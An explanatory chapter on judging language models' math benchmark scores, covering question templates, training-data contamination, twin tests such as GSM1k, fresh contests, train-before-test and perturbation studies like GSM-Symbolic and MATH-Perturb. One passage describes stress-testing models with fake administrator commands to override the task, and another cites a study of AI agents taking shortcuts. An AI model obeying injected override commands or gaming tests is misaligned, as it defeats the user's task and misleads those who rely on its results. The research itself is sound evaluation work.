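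Like the teachers, developers of language models know roughly what the next test will contain. Researchers can detect inflated scores in the same way, by giving the model a test of the same ability that nobody was preparing for.

Training a model also differs from teaching a class in important ways. A class that spends a month on the expected topics has a month less for everything else, whereas a developer can add practice on one topic without removing any on another. Narrow fine-tuning can still lower other scores, though. A developer can also generate millions of practice problems, perhaps enough to cover every template in school maths. If the problems do cover every template, preparing for the test is like teaching the entire multiplication table, and a high score is a fair sign of competence in school maths. The district's old test was useful because pupils were no longer practising for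 it, but an old public benchmark stays online, so it doesn't become a clean check again.

### One question and its template

A GSM8K question that Li, Cui and colleagues (2024) use as an example in *GSM-PLUS* concerns a woman called Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The solver has to find her daily income, which is (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. With N for the number of items produced, a and b for the two amounts used, and p for the price, the template is:

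income = (N − a − b) × p

The names, the product, the two uses, the currency and the period can all change freely. The numbers can change as long as some items are left to sell. Other features stay the same in every question made this way:

- The story includes every number the solver needs and no others.
- Each number enters the calculation once, in the order in which it appears.
- The items are interchangeable, none are lost or broken, and all the remaining ones find a buyer.
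- The question comes at the end and has exactly one correct answer.

One template can produce thousands of questions. Suppose the ducks lay between 10 and 30 eggs, each of the two uses takes between 1 and 9, at least one egg is left, and the price is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 5. Changing only the numbers then gives 7,680 different questions, almost as many as in all of GSM8K. The same line of arithmetic solves every question from the template.

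To test how well models cope with altered questions, Li and colleagues made eight kinds of change to each GSM8K test question. New numbers or new wording leave Janet's template intact. Adding a third use for the eggs, or giving her income and asking for the price, produces a closely related template. Two other changes break the fixed features. In one, Janet feeds two eggs to her parrot and a neighbour replaces them, so the story contains numbers that the solver should ignore. In the other, the story leaves out how many eggs the ducks lay, and the right response is to point this out.

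How predictable the questions appear depends on how finely the analyst divides them into templates. At the coarsest level all of GSM8K has one template, "do some arithmetic", and at the finest every question is unique. Longer problems are harder to sort into templates. If each of eight steps can use any of the four operations, there are 65,536 possible sequences, far more than the number of problems in GSM8K. A long problem can therefore have a new structure even when every step is familiar, and a model that solves it has at least combined those steps correctly.

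Contest questions have templates too. Changing the digits in the AIME question about number bases gives new questions that the same method solves. Finding this method for the first time takes some insight, but a solver who has practised it has much less work to do.

### Judging a new test from a sample

A reader with access to a test's questions can get a reasonable idea of its predictability in an afternoon or two.

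1. Draw about 100 questions at random. The examples in a launch announcement may be untypical, because the builders chose them. With a mostly private benchmark such as FrontierMath, outsiders have too few questions to do this properly.

2. Ignore the names, story and numbers. For each question, write down what the solver knows, how the quantities are related and what the solver has to find, then group the questions that match.

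3. Ask a second person, or a different model, to group the same questions independently. If the two disagree a lot, the results depend on how finely they divided the templates, and it is best to report both.

4. Work out what share of the questions falls into the three largest groups, and what share has a group to itself. The second figure also estimates how likely the next question is to have a new template, by a rule that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If 20 of 100 questions are alone in their group, about 20% of the remaining questions should have templates that the sample missed. With a sample this small, an error of ten percentage points either way would be unremarkable.

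5. Hide the final question in each problem and see how often a solver can still give the answer, compared with blind guessing. A model may remember the full text of a public question, so people or unpublished questions make this a better check.

6. List the features that never change, such as the absence of irrelevant numbers, and count the exceptions.

7. Look for the largest groups in textbooks, past papers and the official training set. Repetition within a test only helps a developer who could have seen the template beforehand. Near copies of individual questions need a separate search.

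The second step requires some understanding of the mathematics, because similar wording doesn't reliably indicate similar structure. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) examined R-Zero, a training method in which a model writes its own practice questions. R-Zero tries to discourage repetition by grouping questions whose wording overlaps. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol to sort 200 of the questions by mathematical structure instead. The three largest types made up 59.5% of the sample, and R-Zero had split the largest into 22 groups. These were practice questions, so the percentage can't be applied to a benchmark, but the same procedure would work on one.

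Automatic methods can help with large tests. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) looks at which features, or recurring patterns in a model's internal activity, each question activates. It counts a test as redundant if its many questions activate few distinct features. Another measure, which takes more computation, is how small a random subset of the questions can be and still rank models in the same order. Across 17 benchmarks, the two measures had a rank correlation of about 0.85. Redundant questions don't always share a template, because questions with different structures can still rank models alike. *BenchScope* (2026) analysed models' scores on 22 benchmarks and found that the number of separate abilities a benchmark measures depends on differences in the structure of its tasks, not on how many topics it covers.

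Once the questions are in groups, scoring each group separately shows whether the model does worse on the rarer types. Suppose three templates make up 60% of a test and a model scores 80% overall. It might solve about 80% of every type, or it might solve every question that uses those three templates and only half of the rest. The score on the rare templates is more relevant to claim 3, that the model can handle unfamiliar mathematics. Even that score can overstate the model's ability, because a template that appears once in the test may have appeared thousands of times in training.

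## Checking how far the model was prepared for the test

A model's training data can contain a benchmark's exact questions, near copies of them, or many other questions of the same type. Only the first two put claim 2 in doubt, but training on the same type of question still gives a model an advantage over models that had less of it.

### Searching the training data

Developers can compare their training data with the test before training begins. The simplest method is to delete training passages that share long runs of words with the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), a paper on training models for long command-line tasks, describes a more thorough search. The researchers compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including GSM8K, two years of AIME papers and MATH-500, a 500-question sample of MATH. They looked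 for identical passages, near-duplicates, and tasks that had the same meaning but different wording.

A search for identical words misses paraphrased questions. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of shortcut-taking by AI agents, cites earlier research on this problem and adds that test content can also reach a model indirectly, through datasets derived from the benchmark. A search by meaning catches more of these cases, but someone has to decide how similar two questions must be to count as a match. For example, the AIME question about number bases, with its digits changed, could count as a near copy or as ordinary practice.

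Most leading developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can rarely make this decision. They have to look for signs of preparation in the model's behaviour.

### Asking the model to finish the question

A model that has memorised a question can often complete it from its opening words. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used this to test small open models from Alibaba (Qwen2.5) and Meta (Llama 3.1). One MATH-500 question is "For how many positive integers n > 1 is 2^24 a perfect nth power?" Given only the words up to "is", Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B produced a different question.

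The table shows how often two of the models completed a question word for word from the first 60% of its text.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0% | 0% |

Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, so the model could complete questions from tests that were already public but none from the two later ones. It also correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500 questions from only 60% of the text, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. The newer tests are a useful baseline because some endings are easy to guess. When given 80% of the text instead, both models completed a few AIME 2025 questions exactly, although neither could have seen them.

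These leaks had already confused research on reinforcement learning. Several teams had found that Qwen2.5 improved on maths benchmarks even when trained with random rewards, which should teach a model nothing about maths. Wu and colleagues got the same result on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but not with Llama. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and Qwen2.5 improved steadily on these only when the rewards were correct. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards had mainly helped the model retrieve memorised answers. Part of the apparent gain also came from the model adapting to the test's chat format.

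The completion test can miss a question if the model was trained on a reworded version, and a commercial chatbot may answer a fragment instead of continuing it. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's answers and doesn't train it to reproduce the question, so a model could be trained on a test question this way and still be unable to complete it. A successful completion also doesn't show how much the leak raised the score, because the model might have solved the question anyway.

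### Writing a twin of the test

A direct way to measure the effect on the score is to write a new test as similar as possible to the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their company, Scale AI, paid people about $180,000 to produce a private counterpart called GSM1k. The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote a new one that needed a given number of steps, without using language models. Other workers then solved each problem independently, and the team discarded problems where the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained after these checks and a final selection to match the size of GSM8K's answers.

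Comparing scores on GSM1k and GSM8K is only useful if the two sets are equally hard. When 19 people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.4 from GSM1k, so the new problems may be slightly easier. Two models that predate GSM8K also showed little difference between the sets, but this is weak evidence because models that old solve hardly any of the problems in either.

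The results below come from 2024.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Yi 34B Chat | 68.5% | 65.0% | 3.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4% | 90.0% | 1.4 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 78.8% | 74.8% | 4.0 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 87.4% | 85.4% | 2.0 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0% | 75.5% | 3.5 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 |
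| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |

Each set has only a little over a thousand questions, so a difference of two or three points could easily be chance. The size of a drop also depended on the prompt. When the team used a different set of worked examples, Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's grew from 0.5 to 3.5. The pattern across model families is more reliable than any single figure. Almost every Phi and Mistral model did worse on the twin set, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

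Zhang and colleagues then looked for signs that leaked questions had caused the drops. They measured how much probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test questions, assuming that a model assigns more to text it has seen in training. Models that assigned more probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, a maths model, had one of the largest drops, 7.2 points, yet assigned the questions relatively little probability. The Llemma models assigned them a high probability and showed almost no drop. Llemma's developers had published its training data and found a handful of GSM8K questions there, so a small leak doesn't necessarily inflate a score.

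Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have collected training data similar to GSM8K, or chosen between versions of a model by their GSM8K scores. Either practice can produce a drop even if no questions leaked. The leading models may have come from more careful developers, or they may have been good enough at arithmetic that a leak made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data only for its largest model.

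The published GSM1k results cover only models available by July 2024. The nearest equivalent for a later model is a small test by Strohmaier and colleagues, in which o3 solved all 20 newly written problems. Repeating the full comparison on the models of late 2026 would probably reveal little, because a model that solves nearly every school problem cannot score much lower on the new ones. The method would be more informative on a harder test.

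### Using exams that are too new to have leaked

School contests give researchers new and harder tests every year at no cost. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tests models on contests within hours or days of the questions' release, with four attempts at each question. A model released before a contest can't have been trained on its exact questions.

To check how far models were prepared for the AIME, the researchers compared their scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams. The 2024 exam was a popular benchmark and had been online for a year when the 2025 exam came out. Models could score lower in 2025 because the questions were harder, so the researchers used human results to adjust for difficulty. A model that matched the 90th percentile of contestants in 2025, for example, should score close to the 90th percentile in 2024. Most models scored 10 to 20 points higher than expected on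 the 2024 exam, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview scored nearly 60 points higher. The differences were much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent contest run by students at Harvard and MIT.

The excess on AIME 2024 may not all come from leaked questions. Developers were also using the exam to compare versions of their models, which Balunović and colleagues count as contamination too. The cause makes little difference when predicting how a model will do on the next exam. AIME 2024 scores from that period were typically about 10 to 20 points too high.

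The scores on the new paper were still impressive. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, averaged 81.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 84.4% for the top 1% of human contestants. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, averaged 70.0%. The reported margin of error for o1 is about 7 points, but it was calculated as if four attempts at each of 30 questions were 120 separate questions, so the uncertainty about a future paper could be up to twice as large.

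A new exam can also contain old questions. Using an AI research tool, Balunović and colleagues found that 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems had similar versions online. One is the question about number bases, which reduces to finding the values of b for which b + 7 divides 9b + 7. Somebody had already asked this on Quora, without the step of converting the numbers from base b.

Most of the eight problems with online versions were among the easier ones, and Balunović and colleagues think they didn't affect the overall results. A calculation supports them. An average of 81.7% is 24.5 problems out of 30, so even if o1 solved all eight purely from memory, it solved 16.5 of the other 22, or 75%.

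Models have continued to score highly on new exams since then. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a later paper from the MathArena project, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have to write proofs. We can rule out training on an exam's questions only for models that were finished by the time it appeared, so the release dates need checking. Because contests keep much the same style from year to year, even a new exam can't show how much a model was trained on that type of question.

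### Giving every model the same practice

Developers have good reasons to train models on useful kinds of questions, and doing so isn't cheating, but it can make one model look better than another with the same underlying ability. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proposed removing this advantage by giving every model a large amount of the same practice before comparing scores, since outsiders can't undo the practice a model has already had.

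The researchers began with 56 pretrained models and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers had started to add question-and-answer material to pretraining. More computation in pretraining generally raises scores, so they needed to compare older and newer models with the same amount. They fitted this equation:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the computation used in pretraining, and c is the point at which scores begin to rise above guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of the newer models after accounting for computation. θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and 19 points on GSM8K.

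Next, they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same material. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. For GSM8K it was about 600,000 maths problems, including many rewritten from GSM8K's own training questions. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little. Afterwards, θ was small and no longer statistically significant on either test. The remaining differences closely followed the amount of pretraining computation.

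The researchers also fine-tuned copies of the older models, except the smallest, on the practice material and compared them with the older models as released. The copies led by about as much as the newer models had. Giving both groups further practice removed the lead again.

A test of question formats makes it unlikely that leaked questions produced the original lead. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no lead under the usual scoring, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice with lettered options, a large lead appeared. On MMLU, dropping the lettered format made the lead disappear. The newer models were better at multiple-choice questions but didn't necessarily know more.

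In the equation S = G + P, this procedure gives every model roughly the same preparation, P, so the remaining differences in score reflect general ability, G. The correction moved models by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking of 56, and one model moved by 21. Progress since November 2023, measured as the improvement in the best scores for a given amount of computation, shrank to about a sixth of its apparent size.

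As released, the newer models did solve more school problems, so they were the better choice for a user with such problems to solve. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show that an older model could catch up after fine-tuning that took very little computation compared with pretraining. The 19-point lead was therefore poor evidence of greater general ability.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) recommend making their method a standard part of benchmarking where possible. It requires access to the model's parameters and many suitable practice questions. Outsiders therefore can't apply it fully to most leading commercial models, and no large public collection of practice problems exists for a test like FrontierMath.

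### When practice questions work as well as the test questions

A benchmark's training and test sets give researchers another way to look for memorisation. If a model has only memorised the questions it practised on, it will do much better on those than on the held-out ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked whether this comparison still works for models trained with reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of a model on the training questions and another directly on the test questions, then gave both copies the test. They define the "Oracle Performance Gap" as:

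gap = (score after training on the test questions − score after training on the training questions) / (score after training on the test questions)

These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. DeepScaler is a collection of maths problems, and HeadQA contains exam questions for health professionals.

| Benchmark | Before | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
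| MATH | 68.8% | 74.8% | 74.4% | −0.5% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.1% | 91.8% | 0.7% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7% | 44.7% | 42.6% | −5.1% |
| HeadQA | 52.2% | 75.1% | 75.6% | 0.7% |

Training on the actual test questions gave almost no advantage over training on similar ones, but with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, the gap on MATH was 35%. However, both fine-tuned copies scored lower on MATH than the original model, so supervised fine-tuning is an awkward comparison.

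Chen and colleagues conclude that testing a model on unseen questions is no longer enough to measure how well it generalises. Their result can also be read more favourably, as showing that whatever the model learned from the training questions worked equally well on the test questions, which is what claim 2 requires. But a narrow skill would produce equal scores on practised and held-out questions just as a broad one would, so a small difference between those scores is good evidence for claim 2 and almost none for claim 3.

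In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 maths problems with very similar content and tested it on problems that were progressively less similar. It gained 17.5 points on the most similar problems, less than one point on the next group, and nothing on the third. On the least similar problems it scored 2.5 points below the original model, but each group had 80 problems, so this is a difference of two problems and could be chance. It is more certain that the gain shrank quickly as the problems became less similar, which an ordinary held-out set drawn from the same narrow collection would not have shown.

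All of these results come from two small Qwen2.5 models, which is a problem given what Wu and colleagues found about that family. If both halves of MATH were already in Qwen2.5's pretraining data, it would matter little which half the model was trained on later. Chen and colleagues reply that training clearly improved on the original model. This doesn't rule out a leak, because training can also help a model retrieve what it has memorised. The HeadQA result provides better support, since the model gained 23 points there and the gap was still under 1%.

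### Who has seen the FrontierMath problems

Most FrontierMath problems are private, so they are unlikely to leak through the web. Developers' access to them is a bigger concern. Balunović and colleagues object that outsiders cannot verify results on a private benchmark, and that giving some organisations access makes the competition unfair.

Epoch AI explained its arrangement with OpenAI over the FrontierMath benchmark in January 2025, after criticism that it had not been open about OpenAI's funding. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, had access to the solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI was also preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. When Epoch AI later added Tier 4, it gave OpenAI access to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems and their solutions, and held back the other 20.

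Held-back problems allow the same kind of comparison as GSM1k. If access had inflated OpenAI's scores, its models should do better on the problems the company could see. In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI had access to (18%) and 10 of the 20 held-back problems (50%), the opposite of what training on the accessible problems would produce.

The comparison uses few problems, though, so a model that solves about 31% of them overall could show a gap of up to roughly 27 points in either direction by chance alone. The actual gap of 32 points is slightly larger, which suggests that the held-back problems were easier for the model. A difference in difficulty could hide some benefit from access. Testing other companies' models on the same two groups would help separate the two effects, because those companies had access to neither group.

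The June 2026 revision changed many of the problems, so the old division may no longer apply. The exact division hardly matters for GPT-6 Astra, which failed only one of the 41 unpublished Tier 4 problems, and so at most one of those that OpenAI couldn't see. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 36 of the 41 (87.8%), and its developer, Anthropic, had no access to OpenAI's subset. Access to the problems therefore probably explains little of Astra's score. Practice on similar problems could still explain much of it, and a held-back subset can't detect that, because its problems come from the same source as the rest.

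## Changing the questions and measuring the drop

Held-back questions usually look much like the public ones, so a model can do well on them by following familiar patterns. Researchers can find out how much it depends on those patterns by altering a question in a controlled way and checking whether the model still solves it. In the question about Janet's ducks, the correct income was (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. A researcher could alter it in three main ways:

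- Change the names and numbers but keep the template. Janet becomes Omar, whose hens lay 23 eggs. If accuracy falls across many questions altered like this, the model may have memorised the originals, or the new sums may be harder.
- Add an irrelevant sentence, for example that two of the eggs are brown. A drop suggests that the model relies on the convention that every number in a story matters.
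- Change the problem so that the familiar solution fails. If customers only buy boxes of six eggs, Janet sells one box for $12 and has three eggs left over. A model that still answers $18 is applying the usual method without checking that it fits. A drop can also mean that the new problems are simply harder.

Changing the numbers in a question or adding irrelevant sentences tests claim 2, that a model can answer new questions of the same kind. Problems where the familiar solution no longer works come closer to testing claim 3, that it can handle unfamiliar mathematics.

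### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known experiment of this kind came from Apple in October 2024. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from the GSM8K test set into templates. For each template, they listed the names and numbers that could fill the gaps and set conditions to keep the answer a whole number. They generated 50 variants of every question, 5,000 in all, and tested 25 models on them, from small open models to OpenAI's o1-preview.

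A further version of the questions included a clause that seemed relevant but made no difference to the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

These are the results for some of the models.

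| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (fine-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing the names and numbers lowered most models' scores by a few points, and the numbers had a larger effect than the names. Adding the irrelevant clause lowered scores far more. Phi-3 Mini's score fell by more than 65 points, and even that of o1-preview, the most robust model, fell by almost 19. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the clause generally didn't help.

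Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models can't do genuine logical reasoning and instead reproduce steps from their training data. The irrelevant clauses are the best evidence for this, but some of them are poor tests. One question asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins if the buyers plan to donate three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The expected answer is $60, since donating food doesn't change what it cost. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. A person might do the same, because the question presents the donation as a condition and people normally mention conditions for a reason.

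### The re-evaluation

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with new names and numbers on 20 of the open models. They wanted to know which drops were too large to be chance, so they fitted this equation for each model:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + β × V

V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant, so β measures the effect of altering the question. The baseline, a, differs between templates because some problems are harder than others. The researchers redrew the 100 templates at random 2,000 times, allowing repeats, and checked how much β changed.

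Only 8 of the 20 models had a statistically significant change, meaning that chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Testing 20 models at this threshold should give about one false alarm even if every change is due to chance. After a correction for this, only Phi-2's change was still significant, a fall from 60.0% to 39.7%.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase in the numbers' range. To allow for this, Długosz and colleagues gave each question a "number load", the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written in digits. A question containing 10 and 100, for example, has a load of 1 + 2 = 3. When they added the load to the equation, the effect of altering the question stayed significant for only four of the eight models: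 Phi-2, Gemma 2 9B, Mathstral 7B and Llama 3 8B. After they corrected for testing many models, the effect was again significant only for Phi-2.

Even Phi-2's drop seems to come largely from arithmetic errors. When it wrote a short program for each question and a computer did the arithmetic, it scored 63.0% on the original questions and 66.6% on the variants. It could evidently set up the calculation for the new questions about as well as for the old ones.

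The re-run also casts doubt on some of the original figures. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported their largest drop for new names and numbers, 24 points, for Gemma 7B, but Długosz and colleagues measured a drop of 0.3 points. The original results also show five pretrained models with the same variant scores as their fine-tuned versions, which looks like a copying error.

The drop was still there in the re-run, where 19 of the 20 models did worse on the variants and the average fall across all 20 was 5.3 points. These results aren't independent, because every model answered the same questions, and easy numbers in the originals would have helped them all. The most plausible reading is that models generally do slightly worse on the variants, partly because the sums are harder, and that most individual models show no clear evidence of memorisation.

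Długosz and colleagues did not test the irrelevant clauses, so their criticism does not cover the largest drops in GSM-Symbolic. Those drops are also far too large to be due to chance.

### How large a drop could be chance

Suppose a model solves 85 of the 100 original questions. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score, is:

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 0.036

The standard error is 3.6 percentage points. If the model averages 80% on the variants, the drop of 5 points is only 1.4 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 16% of the time. In the re-run, Mistral 7B dropped by exactly 5 points, and the corresponding probability in the full analysis was 19%.

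The calculation assumes the model has the same 85% chance of answering each question correctly. Real models are more consistent, which makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the model always solves 70 of the templates, whatever the numbers, and has an even chance on each of the other 30. It still averages 85%, but chance now affects only those 30, and the standard error of the drop falls to 2.7 points. A 5-point drop still isn't quite enough to rule out chance at the usual threshold.

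Generating more variants hardly improves the precision of the measured drop. With 5,000 variants, the average score on them is already precise, but the score on the original questions still comes from 100 answers. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact, which is why most of the drops they measured appeared significant.

The measured drop also depends on which templates are chosen. If a model does badly on new versions of percentage problems and ten of the 100 templates involve percentages, another sample of 100 with only three such templates would show a smaller drop. Adding more variants of the same templates can't correct for this. In the simple case where the model has an 85% chance of answering each question correctly, a researcher would need about 400 templates to have a four in five chance of detecting a true drop of 5 points. GSM1k, the newly written counterpart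 to GSM8K, had 1,205 different problems.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also took the variation between their 50 sets of variants as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma 2 9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. But a model with an independent 79% chance of answering each question correctly would typically show a gap of about 18 points between the best and worst of 50 sets.

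The researchers replied to criticism of their statistics by arguing that someone who truly understands a question should solve every version of it, so scores should hardly vary. They accepted that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions. They have a point about consistency, since a model that solves one version of a simple problem and fails another doesn't have a reliable grasp of it. But only a better score on the published version than on new ones would suggest that a model had memorised the test, and a model can be inconsistent without showing that gap.

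### Making the usual method fail

In *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote a simple and a hard variation of 279 problems from the most difficult level of MATH. The simple variation made a small change that left the original method intact. The hard variation also stayed close to the original wording, but the original method no longer worked.

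In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. The problem asks for the probability that the three are in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups of three and 10 consecutive ones, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the second presenter must be sitting next to both the first and the third. The three must therefore be in consecutive seats with the second presenter in the middle. This is true of a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the hard version wrong in 10 of 20 attempts, and in some of the wrong attempts it treated it as the original problem and answered 1/12.

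The models worked without a calculator or code.

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The simple changes had little effect on the best models. The results for MetaMath-13B, an older maths model, are an example of memorisation. It solved 32% of the original problems from MATH's training set but only 5% of those from the test set. After the simple changes, it solved between 7% and 8% of each group.

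All 18 models that Huang and colleagues tested did much worse on the hard versions, but these also require more difficult mathematics, so a model that had never seen the originals would presumably find them harder too. To separate memorisation from difficulty, the researchers read 20 errors from each of two models, sampled from problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to a memorised method or assumption. These are rough figures from small samples, but they suggest most of the errors had other causes.

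Giving the models the original problem and its solution as an example raised most models' scores on the hard versions by less than 5 points. The example supplied some useful mathematics, but it also led models to copy a method that didn't fit, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

Huang and colleagues expected this tendency to reuse methods to become the next major obstacle as models made fewer ordinary mistakes. The newest models they tested date from around the beginning of 2025, so the experiment can't show whether that happened.

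### Increasing the change in steps

A single altered version of a question shows only whether a model copes with one amount of change. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, altered the 100 original questions behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways, each at five levels. Six of the changes preserve the answer, and the seventh makes the question unanswerable. After automatic checks, 4,473 altered questions remained.

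Golsefid summarised the results with a weighted accuracy that gives more credit for questions whose text changed more:

stability = sum of (c × m) / sum of m

c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and m is the fraction of the text that changed. For some of the changes, the table compares this figure with ordinary accuracy on the original questions.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
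|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Rewording | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Typing errors | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

Adding irrelevant sentences to questions barely affected o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, but GPT-4o mini, from 2024, lost about 21 points. This suggests that the weakness that caused the biggest drops in GSM-Symbolic is less severe in stronger models. But the two experiments used different sentences, and Mirzadeh and colleagues chose theirs to seem relevant, so the exact sizes of the drops are not comparable.

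Conflicting instructions lowered every model's score. The mildest were hints to consider a different operation, and the strongest were fake administrator commands to override the task. A model that obeys such a command may still be able to solve the problem, so these drops are better evidence of how a model handles instructions than of its mathematical ability.

On the unanswerable questions, the models seem to be much better at noticing missing information than impossible premises. When a question left out essential information, they pointed this out or declined to answer 92% to 95% of the time. When a question had an impossible premise, Phi-4-mini did so 47% of the time, and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini only 7% to 8%. Those three usually worked out a number anyway, as o3 sometimes did with the nonsensical word problems that Strohmaier and colleagues gave it. Golsefid's request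 for a final numerical answer may have encouraged this, though the models resisted the same request when information was missing.

### Searching for the hardest variant

A random sample of a question's variants can miss the ones a model is most likely to get wrong. For example, one GSM-Symbolic template is a question about how long someone takes to peel and sauté a quantity of food, given a peeling speed, a batch size and a cooking time. Thousands of combinations of numbers fit the template, and a model may fail on only a few of them.

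Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, search for these failures automatically. They first collect 200 correct solutions that the model has written for versions of the same template, and average the model's internal activity over each one. For a new version, they calculate how far the activity, h, is from the average of the correct solutions, μ:

distance = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Σ measures how much the correct solutions normally vary, so an unusual difference adds more to the distance than a common one. A large distance is a fairly good sign that an answer is wrong. When the researchers compared wrong and correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B on GSM-Symbolic, the wrong one had the larger distance about 80% of the time. The search changes one name or number at a time, keeps the 16 versions with the largest distances, and repeats this for 15 rounds.

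Qwen2.5-72B scored 2.2 points lower on random variants of the questions than on the originals, and 9.0 points lower on the variants the search explored. For Llama 3.2 3B, the drops were 9.7 and 17.6 points. Llama 3.1 70B lost only 2.3 points even on the variants the search explored. All seven models in the experiment were open models from 2024.

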